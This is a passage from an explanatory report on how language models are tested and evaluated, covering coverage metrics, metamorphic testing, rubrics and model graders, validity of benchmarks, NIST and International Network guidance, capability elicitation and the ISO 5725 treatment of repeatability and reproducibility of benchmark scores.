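| 6,000 | 1,050 | 1,050 | Highest class |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Boundary |
| 1,001 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Boundary |
| 4,999 | 799.80 | 799.80 | Boundary |
| 5,000 | 850 | **800** | Boundary |

Only the last test exposes the mistake.

Test coverage is the share of a defined set of items that a group of tests exercises. For branch coverage, the items are the outcomes of each decision in the code. This program makes two decisions, whether the salary is over 1,000 and whether it is over 5,000, so it has four branches. A salary of 600 is below both thresholds and a salary of 6,000 is above both, so testing these two salaries achieves 100% branch coverage. The program passes both tests despite its fault.

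Branch coverage also cannot reveal code that the developer forgot to write. If the developer had left out the new charge, the program would have had only two branches, and tests at 600 and 3,000 would have covered both. The tester would notice the omission only by reading the tax rule and trying a salary of 5,000 or more. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests ran, so even for a program of a few lines, the tester needs the specification to find out whether the code is correct.

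### The same techniques on a prompt

A tester can also divide questions to the tax adviser into classes, for example by whether the employee received a bonus, how many foreign countries they worked in (none, one or several), and how long they stayed abroad (a short or a long time). This stops the tester from writing a hundred questions about bonuses and none about foreign work.

But the classes don't justify testing only one question from each. In the payroll function, salaries of 3,001 and 3,002 follow the same path through the code, so a correct result for one is strong evidence that the other will be correct too. Two questions about Portugal that differ only in wording produce different numbers throughout the model, and its construction doesn't guarantee that the answers will agree. The model may answer correctly when the employee writes "Portugal" and wrongly when the employee writes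 "Lisbon".

Testing at boundary values carries over in part. Many tax treaties attach consequences to a stay of more than 183 days, so questions about 183 and 184 days make good tests. But this boundary is in the law, and the model has no line of code that compares a number with 183. Its answers may go wrong at 150 days or for reasons unrelated to the length of the stay. Most features of a prompt, such as tone, spelling or the order of the facts, have no scale on which to find a boundary.

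Branch coverage transfers least well to language models. The software that runs a model mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every prompt, and the differences between good and bad answers come from the numbers it multiplies. One question about a bonus would run nearly all of the code that a question about Portugal uses. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 accordingly applies structure-based techniques to the code beneath the model "rather than the model as a whole". Testing that code is still worthwhile, because an ordinary unit test could find a bug that cut off long prompts and spoiled every answer that depended on the missing text.

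### Neuron coverage

Researchers have looked for something inside the model that could take the place of branches. A neural network consists of small computing units, called neurons, each of which combines its inputs into an output number. In 2017 Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage with their testing tool DeepXplore. It is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates beyond a chosen threshold *t*:

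neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds *t* for some test input) / (number of all neurons)

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. For one input, four of them exceed a threshold of 0, so neuron coverage is 67%. If the threshold is 0.75, only one does, and coverage is 17% for the same network and input. Branch coverage has no such threshold, because a program either takes a branch or does not.

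Neuron coverage can be too easy to achieve when the threshold is low. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100% coverage, and reports finding unusual behaviour after coverage was complete.

Harel-Canada and colleagues found little evidence that tests with higher coverage find more faults. They generated 2,095 sets of test images, more than 200,000 images in all, for eight networks that classified pictures or steered cars. They used methods that make small changes to an image to mislead the network, and added a term that rewarded activating more neurons. The correlation between coverage and the share of images that misled the network was strong and positive in only 2 of 64 results, and negative in 33. Coverage was also negatively correlated with how natural the images were in 44 of 64 results.

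Other studies of image networks had similar results. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven coverage criteria with the number of faults found, in 210 combinations of criterion, model, dataset and test size, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined a more elaborate criterion modelled on one for safety-critical aircraft software. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, the criterion's correlation with the share of misleading images was −0.54, whereas a tester would want a positive correlation. This was a small additional experiment on a single network.

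*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the criteria responded to an input's novelty and hardly at all to the error. The criteria were better at measuring variety, as coverage rose as expected with input diversity in 26 of 33 configurations and with the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more misleading inputs, 4.56% more according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction.

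These results may not apply to ordinary mistakes about tax law, because the studies mostly counted deliberately constructed misleading inputs as faults. Ren and colleagues also used models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5, which are much smaller than current commercial models. Only the developer of a commercial model could calculate its neuron coverage, because that requires access to the model's internals.

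Defenders of neuron coverage can also point out that code coverage has the same weakness. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite earlier research that found no correlation between code coverage and defect detection in ordinary software. They don't call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation. Code coverage, however, also helps testers choose what to test next. If no test has run the branch for salaries over 5,000, the tester knows which rule is untested and how to test it. Learning that no test has activated neuron 48,213 usually doesn't help the tester choose another test.

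### Ordinary programs without an oracle

Missing oracles were a known problem long before language models. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it or if checking its output is too difficult in practice. Some such programs calculate an answer that nobody knows yet, and others produce more output than anyone can check. Weyuker discussed ways to test them anyway, such as running simple cases with known answers or comparing their output with that of a second, independently written program.

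Incomplete specifications are just as familiar in ordinary software. In the 25023 draft, which covers such products, ISO/IEC notes that it is "very difficult to specify completely" what stakeholders need at the start of development, and it expects evaluators to revise the requirements and measure again as a project goes on. Anyone who rejects a language model merely because its specification is incomplete would have to reject most business software too.

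The question about Portugal may have no single correct answer, unlike a computation of the next digits of pi, which has one even if the tester cannot obtain it. Weyuker's methods help with a tax calculation whose result is unknown, but a tester cannot use them to decide which of two defensible pieces of advice is better.

### Checking relations between answers

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, does not require knowing the right answer to any one question. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether the two outputs are related as expected.

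Suppose a tester hasn't worked out the total tax for an employee with several allowances, but knows that the employee's income is well into the 20% range and crosses no further threshold. Raising the bonus by 1,000 should therefore raise the tax by exactly 200. The tester asks the model for the tax with a bonus of 2,000, and then with a bonus of 3,000. If the model answers 1,310 and 1,560, the difference is 250, so the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the correct amount in either case.

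If the model answers 1,310 and 1,510, the relation holds and the model passes. But both answers could be 90 too low, for instance because the model deducted an allowance that no longer applies. Passing the test therefore shows only that any errors are consistent, although failing it does prove that there is an error.

When the advice is written in words, the tester can change the employee's name, reorder the facts or replace "Portugal" with "Lisbon". None of these changes should affect whether the model warns about foreign tax. Someone has to judge whether two answers give the same warning, but this is much easier than judging whether the warning is right. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, the tester also needs to ask each version of the question several times before attributing a difference to the change.

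Developers of driving systems have used the method too. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe DeepTest, a tool that applies it to networks that predict steering angles. If the tool slightly shifts or tilts a picture of a road, the network should steer in roughly the same direction. Someone again has to set the threshold for how much deviation counts as "roughly the same".

### Rubrics and model graders

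A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points, for grading an answer that has no single correct wording. For the question about Portugal, a tax accountant might write a rubric that gives 3 points for saying that Portugal may tax the income earned there, 2 for asking how many days the employee stayed, and 2 for explaining that the bonus is taxable. It might subtract 5 for wrongly saying that no tax return is necessary. An answer that makes the points about Portuguese tax and the bonus but doesn't ask about the days would get 5 of 7 points, or 71%.

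The accountant has in effect written a small specification for one prompt. This method can work well on a large scale. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), for example, uses criteria written by physicians to grade answers in 5,000 conversations about health. But a rubric doesn't reward good points or penalize mistakes that its author did not foresee. It also doesn't establish whether 71% is good enough. A tester could fail any answer that omits the warning about Portugal, which would often be more useful than a total.

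Grading thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so evaluators often have a second language model apply the rubric. This model is a partial oracle, and it needs testing too. Evaluators usually have people grade a sample of the same answers and check how often they agree with the model. Weyuker's comparison with a second program depended on the two programs being written independently, which made them unlikely to contain the same mistake. Two language models trained on much of the same text are not independent. If both learned from the same outdated web page about Portuguese tax, the grader may mark the other model's error as correct. A specific criterion reduces this risk, because checking whether an answer mentions the length of the stay takes far less knowledge of tax law than judging the advice as a whole.

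### Can a behaviour document serve as a specification?

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, which it reorganized on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) lists the five values that the guidance now follows: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it asks the model to serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and to treat their instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment where instructions don't cover a situation.

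The document is a specification in the broad sense that it states requirements, but a tester can apply some parts more precisely than others. A tester can derive test cases from a firm boundary much as they would from the tax rule. They write prompts that ask the model to cross the boundary and check whether it does, although people will disagree about borderline cases.

The values are harder to use. If the employee asks about Portugal and adds, "Just answer yes or no," a one-word answer follows the instruction, but a longer one that mentions the 183 days might be more honest about the uncertainty and show more care for an employee who could face a penalty. The Model Spec contains reasons for either answer, so two careful graders could apply it to the same answer and reach different verdicts. Such a test would not meet the second condition on the UC Irvine slide, which is an unambiguous check.

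A detailed rule would avoid this disagreement but would cover fewer cases. Nobody at OpenAI could have written a rule for every combination of bonus, country and requested answer length, while honesty and care apply to all of them. OpenAI's choice of broader, less precise guidance is sensible for a product that people use for almost anything, but it moves work from the document's writers to the testers.

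People hold human professionals to general standards. Accountants, for example, have a duty of due care that no one has spelled out for each client. Disciplinary panels can still decide cases, partly because earlier decisions show how the duty applies to particular facts. A developer could give testers similar guidance by publishing difficult prompts with acceptable and unacceptable answers and the reasons for each. Each example would be a test case, and testers could use a collection of them to measure how often graders agree.

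Even without such a collection, testers can use the values to identify clear failures. An answer that invents a Portuguese tax exemption violates honesty on any reasonable interpretation. It is much harder for testers to establish from the document alone that an answer was right, and even then they would have shown only that the model behaves as OpenAI wants, which may not be what the employer needs. The tester also has to record which version of the Model Spec a test relies on, because a rubric based on the style rules OpenAI dropped in October would now take points off answers that ignore those rules.

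## What makes a test valid when a model has no single intended use?

Validation in the ISO 9000 sense needs a specific intended use. For the employer's tax adviser, this might be answering employees' questions about their own payslips. The adviser might then pass only if at least 95 of 100 answers agree with the payroll records.

Psychologists call a test valid if its score supports the interpretation people place on it. Suppose a model gets 87% on a tax exam and its developer concludes that it understands tax law. The exam is valid for this purpose if the score is good evidence of understanding. Validity therefore concerns a test and the conclusions people draw from it, and a valid test can show that a product is useless. Validation, by contrast, judges the product itself.

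NIST has used both meanings. Its risk management framework uses the ISO 9000 definition of validation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which announces NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, refers instead to the validity of evaluations. In its profile for generative AI, reproduced on the website myctrl.tools, NIST also asks organizations to "demonstrate construct validity" for the metrics they use before deployment.

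### Why evaluators turned to psychology

The developer of a general-purpose model can't practically validate it for every use. With 500 occupations and 20 tasks in each, that would take 10,000 validations, each with its own requirements, and customers would think of new uses before the developer had finished. The developer could instead declare "general assistance" to be the single intended use, but nobody can say what evidence would confirm that a model is fit for that use.

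Evaluators mostly measure abilities that many uses have in common, such as mathematical reasoning. Similarly, an exam board doesn't know whether a 16-year-old will become a nurse or a surveyor, so it tests mathematics on the assumption that both jobs will draw on it. But it is harder to observe an ability than to check an answer against a payroll record. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains that psychologists developed the idea of construct validity because they wanted to test things they could not verify directly, such as personality.

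The comparison with schools has a weakness. A person who can answer graduate-level chemistry questions has usually spent years in laboratories, so an employer can infer many abilities that the exam doesn't test. A language model may have learned the same answers from text alone. Exams for people also leave out difficulties that matter for models. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics competition that uses easy numbers because it bans calculators. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

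### Construct, internal and external validity

Evaluators distinguish several kinds of validity, and a test can have one without the others. The 100-question tax exam could go wrong in three ways:

- **Internal validity** is the degree to which a result reflects what the evaluator meant to test, and not a bug, a shortcut or some other accident of the test. If the scoring program rejects "€400" because the answer key contains "400", the model might get 61% when it deserves 87%.
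- **Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. If 80 of the 100 questions ask for tax rates and deadlines, the exam measures recall much better than it measures the ability to advise.
- **External validity** is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. The exam states every relevant fact, but an employee may forget to mention the two months in Portugal.

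These terms also appear in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act until harmonised standards exist. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026).

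Construct validity is not on that list. The omission matters little when an evaluator wants to predict something observable, such as how often a model will give dangerous instructions, because external validity then covers most of what the evaluator needs to show. It matters more when the evaluator reports on an abstract quality such as reasoning, because until somebody defines that quality, the evaluator has nothing outside the test to compare the result with.

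### From science questions to the laboratory

Suppose a model correctly answers 174 of 200 four-option questions in graduate-level biology and chemistry, and its developer announces that the model can assist in a laboratory. That claim depends on several smaller ones.

| Claim | What it needs | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered 87% of these questions correctly | A correct answer key and a scoring program that reads the answers properly | The model found the answers online during the test |
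| It would do about as well on new questions of this kind | A representative sample, a margin of error and a check for contamination | Its training data contained close copies of the questions |
| It has graduate-level knowledge and can reason with it | A definition of this ability, and similar results on other tests of it | It eliminated implausible options without knowing the answer |
| It gives sound advice on laboratory problems | Tests on real problems, graded by scientists | Real problems arrive with important facts missing |
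| People do better laboratory work with its help | A comparison of people working with and without the model | They could have found the same advice with a search engine |

The move from knowledge to advice is especially easy to overlook. An exam question about a failed attempt to copy DNA might list the temperatures, the enzyme and the concentrations, with four explanations to choose from. A student in a laboratory writes "my PCR didn't work" and doesn't mention that the enzyme sat on the bench all weekend. A useful assistant has to ask how the student stored the enzyme. The 200 questions always include the necessary details, so they don't test whether the model would ask for missing ones.

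An evaluator could collect 60 failed experiments whose causes the laboratory later discovered, give the model only what the student knew at the time, and have scientists grade its advice. If models that scored higher on the 200 questions also gave better advice on the 60 failures, the questions would have what psychologists call predictive validity. The evaluator could then use the questions as a cheaper test with some confidence, at least for similar models and laboratories.

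Even good advice may not improve the work. To find out whether it does, an evaluator has to measure uplift, which is how much better people can do a task with a tool than with the alternatives, such as an internet search. If 12 of 20 students complete an experiment with the model's help and 9 of 20 complete it with a search engine, the difference is 15 percentage points. But with so few students, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points worse to 46 points better. A study like this costs far more than running 200 questions and may still not show whether the model helps.

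Guidance on such studies is only beginning to appear. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which came out on 24 November, invites comments on a first draft until 22 February. (SI stands for super intelligence, NIST's newer heading for its AI work.)

A developer that only wants to know which of two models answers science questions better doesn't need laboratory evidence. The announcement's mistake is using evidence for a small claim to support a much larger one.

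### Measurement as a social science problem

Political scientists have long had to measure things like democracy, which people define differently and nobody can observe directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI have the same kind of problem and should borrow the same methods. They adapt a framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier that separates four things, which are easiest to see in the laboratory example:

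1. The background concept is everything people might mean by "assisting in a laboratory", from ordering supplies to designing experiments.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as identifying the cause of a failed experiment from the information a student would have.
3. The measurement instruments are the 60 failures, the instructions to graders and the scoring rule.
4. The measurements are the resulting scores.

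Wallach and colleagues say that machine learning researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instruments, without defining the concept first. Disagreements about what the concept means then stay hidden in code and grading rules, where a laboratory technician who could have contributed to the definition is unlikely to find them. Their framework separates the question of whether the definition captures what matters from the question of whether the instruments measure what was defined, and the two questions need different people to answer them.

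Seemingly small choices of definition can change a test's result. One of their examples is regurgitation, in which a model reproduces pieces of its training data. The evaluator has to decide whether 30 matching tokens are enough to count as a piece or 50 are needed, and whether a translation counts as a near copy. A developer facing a copyright claim and an author making one might reasonably choose different definitions, and they would then measure different rates of regurgitation in the same model.

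The framework also provides ways to find problems with a test when there is no correct score to compare with. Convergent validity requires a test's results to agree with those of already validated tests of the same concept, and discriminant validity requires them not to track things they shouldn't depend on. Wallach and colleagues cite research which found that results on some mathematics benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data. Results on a test of mathematical reasoning should not depend on this frequency, so the correlation is evidence that the test partly measures familiarity with those numbers.

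They anticipate the objection that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They answer that this is no longer enough when people deploy these systems in more and more settings. They tell people who already check their instruments against labelled data that this covers only one narrow kind of validity.

Their case is strongest for concepts such as helpfulness, harm and reasoning, and weaker where a program can check the output. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the model has proved the theorem, and debating the background concept of proof would add little. Such debate matters again when someone uses a hundred such proofs to measure mathematical ability, because they have to decide which theorems to include.

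The social science approach has a drawback for anyone used to ISO validation, because it doesn't produce a pass or a fail. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, though they want a higher standard of evidence when the stakes are high. They also insist that evaluators examine validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. So this approach also needs an intended use, but for the score rather than for the model. For example, an evaluator can plan to use the score to decide whether the model needs extra safeguards before release, without knowing what any customer will do with the model.

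### How benchmarks measure up

Bean and colleagues examined how well researchers justify their benchmarks. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a small language model, GPT-4o mini, reduced them to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept 445. For each one, the experts recorded how its authors defined what they were measuring, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they claimed.

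Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon that their benchmark was meant to measure. Only 52.2% of those definitions were widely agreed, and the rest were contested. So about 41% of the articles gave a widely agreed definition.

Among the benchmarks, 12.3% took all their questions from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% took some. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with an answer key. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

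Of the articles, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. Some compared the benchmark with others that measured something similar (35.2%), with human performance (32.4%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area.

A test's validity can depend on the claim it is used to support, as with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They are less convinced that the score measures logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the benchmark doesn't separate these skills. Models also did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that contamination had raised their scores on the original.

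The review has its own measurement problems. Two experts independently read a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Experts evidently find it hard to agree even on whether a benchmark's definition is contested. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including many of the evaluations that developers use when deciding whether to release a model. It mostly records what researchers wrote down, and a benchmark may be good even if its creators never explained why. Buyers have no easy way to tell whether such a benchmark is good, and NIST still lists as an open question how evaluators can assess the validity of existing benchmarks from public information.

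### What the new guidance asks of evaluators

NIST released its draft guidance, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The Network's document still linked to this draft in July, and no final version had appeared by early December. The guidance is voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate models.

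The first step in NIST's draft best practices is to define the objective. Kristen Smith reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), an article for the trade publication Executive Gov, that NIST wants evaluators to specify the capability they are measuring and the intended use of the measurements. They should also document whether a benchmark measures that capability directly or by proxy. At the end, they should report uncertainty, which NIST discusses at length in a separate publication, AI 800-3, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

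The International Network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, wrote the other document. Its members are government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the document as the Network's first best practice guidance. The guidance builds on the NIST draft but is written for outside evaluators, who often use benchmarks that somebody else made.

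The Network asks these evaluators to precisely define the specific concept or capability they want to measure, which it calls the "measurement construct", to acknowledge what it excludes, and to measure its components separately. It then asks them to justify their choice of tasks and metrics and discuss the limitations. Several of these requests match almost word for word the checklist that Bean and colleagues published eight months earlier, so definitions in AI evaluation are evidently reused as they are among ISO committees, but sooner.

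The Network gives "a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions" as an example of a construct. The 200 questions are a direct measure of this construct, so the evaluator has little to justify. They are at best a related measure of laboratory assistance, and the Network expects evaluators to draw on use cases, threat models and subject experts to build evidence for that relationship. An evaluator can therefore easily establish construct validity by choosing a construct almost identical to the test, which is honest as long as the headline makes the same narrow claim.

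The Network also warns that automated scoring can push evaluators towards tasks a machine can grade. A program can mark 200 multiple-choice answers in a second, but grading advice on 60 failed experiments requires scientists or a carefully checked model grader. An evaluator with a small budget will probably be tempted to redefine laboratory assistance as answering multiple-choice questions.

Neither organization can tell an evaluator which constructs are important, and some critics consider this the most serious gap. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) applied NIST's draft to language models that recommend houses to buyers. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups signed, reports that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, in defining what to measure and why. An evaluator could follow every later step and still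 miss racial steering, the practice of directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race, because nobody had included it in the objective. The groups want NIST's guidance to explicitly include tests for discrimination in high-stakes uses.

### Eliciting a model's best performance

A tester can check a payroll function by entering a salary and recording the result. A language model, however, may fail a question because the instruction is awkward, then answer it correctly when the evaluator rewrites the prompt or gives the model more time to reason. Capability elicitation means adjusting conditions like these to bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't show under its default settings. NIST calls it performance optimization.

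Suppose the model gets 71% of the science questions right with a plain prompt and 87% after the evaluator improves the prompt and increases the reasoning effort. The 71% figure is more informative for a customer who will use the plain prompt. A government office assessing whether the model could help a determined user do something dangerous should look at the 87%, because such a user would also try several prompts. The Network therefore wants elicitation to fit the objective, and says that this does not always mean looking for the upper limit.

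Elicitation can also inflate a score. An evaluator who tries 40 prompts on the same 200 questions and reports the best result has partly selected a prompt that happens to suit those questions. The Network calls failing to use separate data one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator could explore with 4, tune the prompt on 146 and keep 50 unseen for the final result. This protects the result from overfitting but increases the margin of error from about 5 percentage points with 200 questions to about 9 with 50. The Network presents these proportions as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more.

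Elicitation also makes models harder to compare. A shared prompt may suit one model better than another, but if each model gets its own best prompt, the result depends partly on how hard the evaluator worked on each. The Network resolves part of this problem by requiring identical grading in every case, while allowing prompts and settings to differ when the goal is to learn what each model can do.

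A model's success on a problem is stronger evidence about its abilities than its failure. Solving the problem under fair conditions shows that the model can solve it, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator didn't find the right prompt. A claim that a model *cannot* help with something dangerous therefore depends on how thoroughly the evaluator tried, and nobody can prove that no better prompt exists. A model may also be able to solve a problem but rarely do so. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the highest scores came from answers that the model was unlikely to produce.

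### A model or a system?

Evaluators often give a model a search engine, a calculator or a program that lets it check its work and try again. A scaffold is the software that coordinates the model's calls, tools and context. On the 60 failed experiments, a model might identify 31 causes on its own, 38 with access to scientific papers and 43 with a scaffold that makes it list the missing facts before it answers. All three results are correct, but only the first comes close to measuring the model by itself.

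GSM8K already had this difficulty. Its creators gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not obscure its reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have preferred them to build this safeguard into the benchmark, so that scores would not depend on whether an evaluator supplied a calculator.

Even without tools, a test result depends on more than the model. The Network notes that companies may serve the same model with different input length limits, or with its numbers stored at lower precision, which can materially change its capabilities. A customer who chooses a cheaper provider because the developer reported 87% may be buying a slightly different product from the one the developer tested.

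Software engineers address this well by identifying exactly what they tested. The Network likewise asks evaluators to record the provider, the model version, the evaluation code version and all relevant settings. That record makes clear which system produced the result "43 of 60".

A record doesn't establish which system an evaluator should have tested. The Network's document mostly excludes agents, which are systems that use tools and make a series of decisions by themselves, while NIST's draft includes them. NIST also tested at the application level in its ARIA 0.1 pilot, where it measured "contextual robustness", which takes in real-world contexts and users' expectations. NIST matched the test items to the concepts they were meant to measure only after the testing, whereas the Network wants evaluators to define the concept first.

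The buyer of a payroll product tests the version it will install. A general-purpose model has no such final version, because customers keep building new scaffolds around it. Somebody may publish a better scaffold six months after release, and the same model that identified 43 causes might then identify 52. The earlier result remains true of the earlier system, but it was never an upper limit on what people could do with the model.

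### Validating one named deployment

A defender of the ISO definition can reply, largely correctly, that most of these problems disappear once someone decides what the model is for. An employer with a payslip adviser can test the complete system with its actual prompt and tools. It doesn't need to separate the model from the scaffold, find out what the model could do with a better prompt, or have a theory of what it means to understand tax.

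Naming the use also makes thresholds meaningful. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that 90% accuracy may be good enough for a system that assists a person but inadequate for one that acts alone. An employer might accept one error in ten from the adviser if a payroll clerk reviews every answer and catches the errors, but probably shouldn't if the adviser writes to employees directly.

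NIST also supports this approach. In August 2026, it announced a draft framework for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) called TEVV-Athlon (NIST, 2026). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework helps organizations build assessments around their own objectives instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests".

Validation of this kind still takes work. In NFHA's housing evaluation, people who audited the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warned that a provider may withdraw the grading model, which would break the whole procedure. NIST (2026) considers measurement after deployment necessary to validate that a system operates as expected in the real world.

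The reply helps much less when someone has to judge a model before its uses are known. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait for customers to validate their own products. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, it can't take them back when a customer finds a problem. A company choosing among five models for products it hasn't designed yet has a milder version of the same problem.

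Combining customers' validations also doesn't produce an evaluation of the model as a whole. If fifty employers each confirmed that it handles payslips, they would still have learned almost nothing about its advice on failed experiments. Employers have little reason to pay for testing uses other than their own.

Misuse is a further difficulty, because validation confirms that a product fulfils its *intended* use. A developer does not intend its model to help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and it has no list of requirements from the person who wants that help. The developer has to decide beforehand which abilities would matter to such a person, find tests that measure them and try hard to elicit the model's best performance. Those tests need to be valid in the psychologists' sense, even if every customer later validates its own product in the ISO 9000 sense.

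## What do accuracy and repeatability mean when the same prompt gives different answers?

Even a valid test rarely gives a language model exactly the same score twice. People who measure physical things are used to this. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of the ISO 5725 series, starts from the fact that repeated tests on presumably identical items "do not, in general, yield identical results". The series provides a way to divide this variation into parts with different causes.

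### Trueness and precision

ISO divides accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to the true value, and precision is how close the results are to one another. A scale that reads 102.01, 102.00 and 101.99 for a 100-gram reference piece has good precision but poor trueness, while one that reads 97, 100 and 103 has the reverse. "Accuracy" once meant only trueness, but many people expected it to include random scatter too. ISO says the word "trueness" was invented because some doctors and lawyers objected to its negative counterpart, "bias".

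When a laboratory weighs a 100-gram piece, accuracy is a property of the scale and the weight is a property of the piece. A language model can take either role. For an employee who asks about tax, the model is the instrument, and its accuracy is how close its answers come to the truth. For an evaluator who compares models, the model is the object being measured. A score of 72% then corresponds to the weight, and its accuracy is how close it is to the true share of questions the model gets right, so even a bad model can have a very accurate score.

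### Five evaluators and one model

Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-Based Estimation and Inference for Measurement Precision Under ISO 5725*, write the standard's basic model as a sum:

result = general mean + laboratory effect + random error

The laboratory effect is the same for every repeat in one laboratory, perhaps because its scale reads slightly high. The random error is different each time. If the effects and errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

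reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose five evaluators test the same model on the same 1,000 questions. Each runs the benchmark four times within a few hours, since ISO's repeatability conditions require a short interval, and averages the four scores. Each evaluator's single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Evaluator | Average score | Difference from 72 | Squared | What this evaluator did differently |
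|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | −1 | 1 | Used a very short prompt |
| B | 74 | +2 | 4 | Set a higher reasoning effort |
| C | 68 | −4 | 16 | Used a grading program that rejects unusual number formats |
| D | 77 | +5 | 25 | Gave the model a calculator |
| E | 70 | −2 | 4 | Limited the length of answers |

The general mean is 72. The squared differences from it add up to 50, and dividing by 4, one less than the number of evaluators, gives 12.5. Run-to-run noise accounts for 0.25 of this, because an average of four runs still has a variance of 1/4. Subtracting it leaves a between-laboratory variance of 12.25, or a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Adding the run-to-run variance of 1 gives a reproducibility variance of 13.25. As standard deviations, repeatability is therefore 1.0 point and reproducibility is about 3.6 points.

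Two single runs by the same evaluator should differ by no more than about 2.8 points in 95% of cases, which ISO calls the repeatability limit. For single runs by two different evaluators, the corresponding limit is about 10 points. If one developer reports 70% for its model and another reports 77% for its own, a buyer can't tell from these scores which model is better.

More repeats would hardly help the buyer. If each evaluator ran the benchmark 100 times instead of once, the standard deviation between evaluators would fall only from 3.6 to 3.5 points. But an error bar based on one evaluator's repeats would shrink to a tenth of a point, which would make the result look more precise than it is.

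Five evaluators are also too few to estimate reproducibility well. An approximate method described by Takeshita and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2 to 9.6 points for the 3.6-point estimate. They urge extra caution when samples are very small or when differences between laboratories dominate, and both are true here. In their simulations, the between-laboratory variance was at most twice the repeatability variance, but in this example it is 12 times as large.

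"Reproducibility" has other meanings too. In the gauge studies that manufacturers use to check measuring equipment, it covers only the differences between laboratories, which would be 3.5 points here. AI developers often call a result reproducible if the same code returns the same output, which is closer to what ISO calls repeatability.

### What counts as a laboratory effect?

In a chemistry laboratory, the effect might come from a thermometer or a technician's habits, while in a benchmark it comes from the evaluation protocol, mainly the prompt format, model settings, tools and grader.

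These effects can be far larger than 3.5 points. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on 70 research-level physics problems from the CritPt benchmark. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, tested the same model on 56 of these problems in their original wording and measured 82.6%. The choice of problems explains little of the gap. Even if all the correct answers in the first test had been among those 56, the score on them would have been only about 40%. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the evaluation. They gave the model tools and derived their own answer key because they didn't have the official one.

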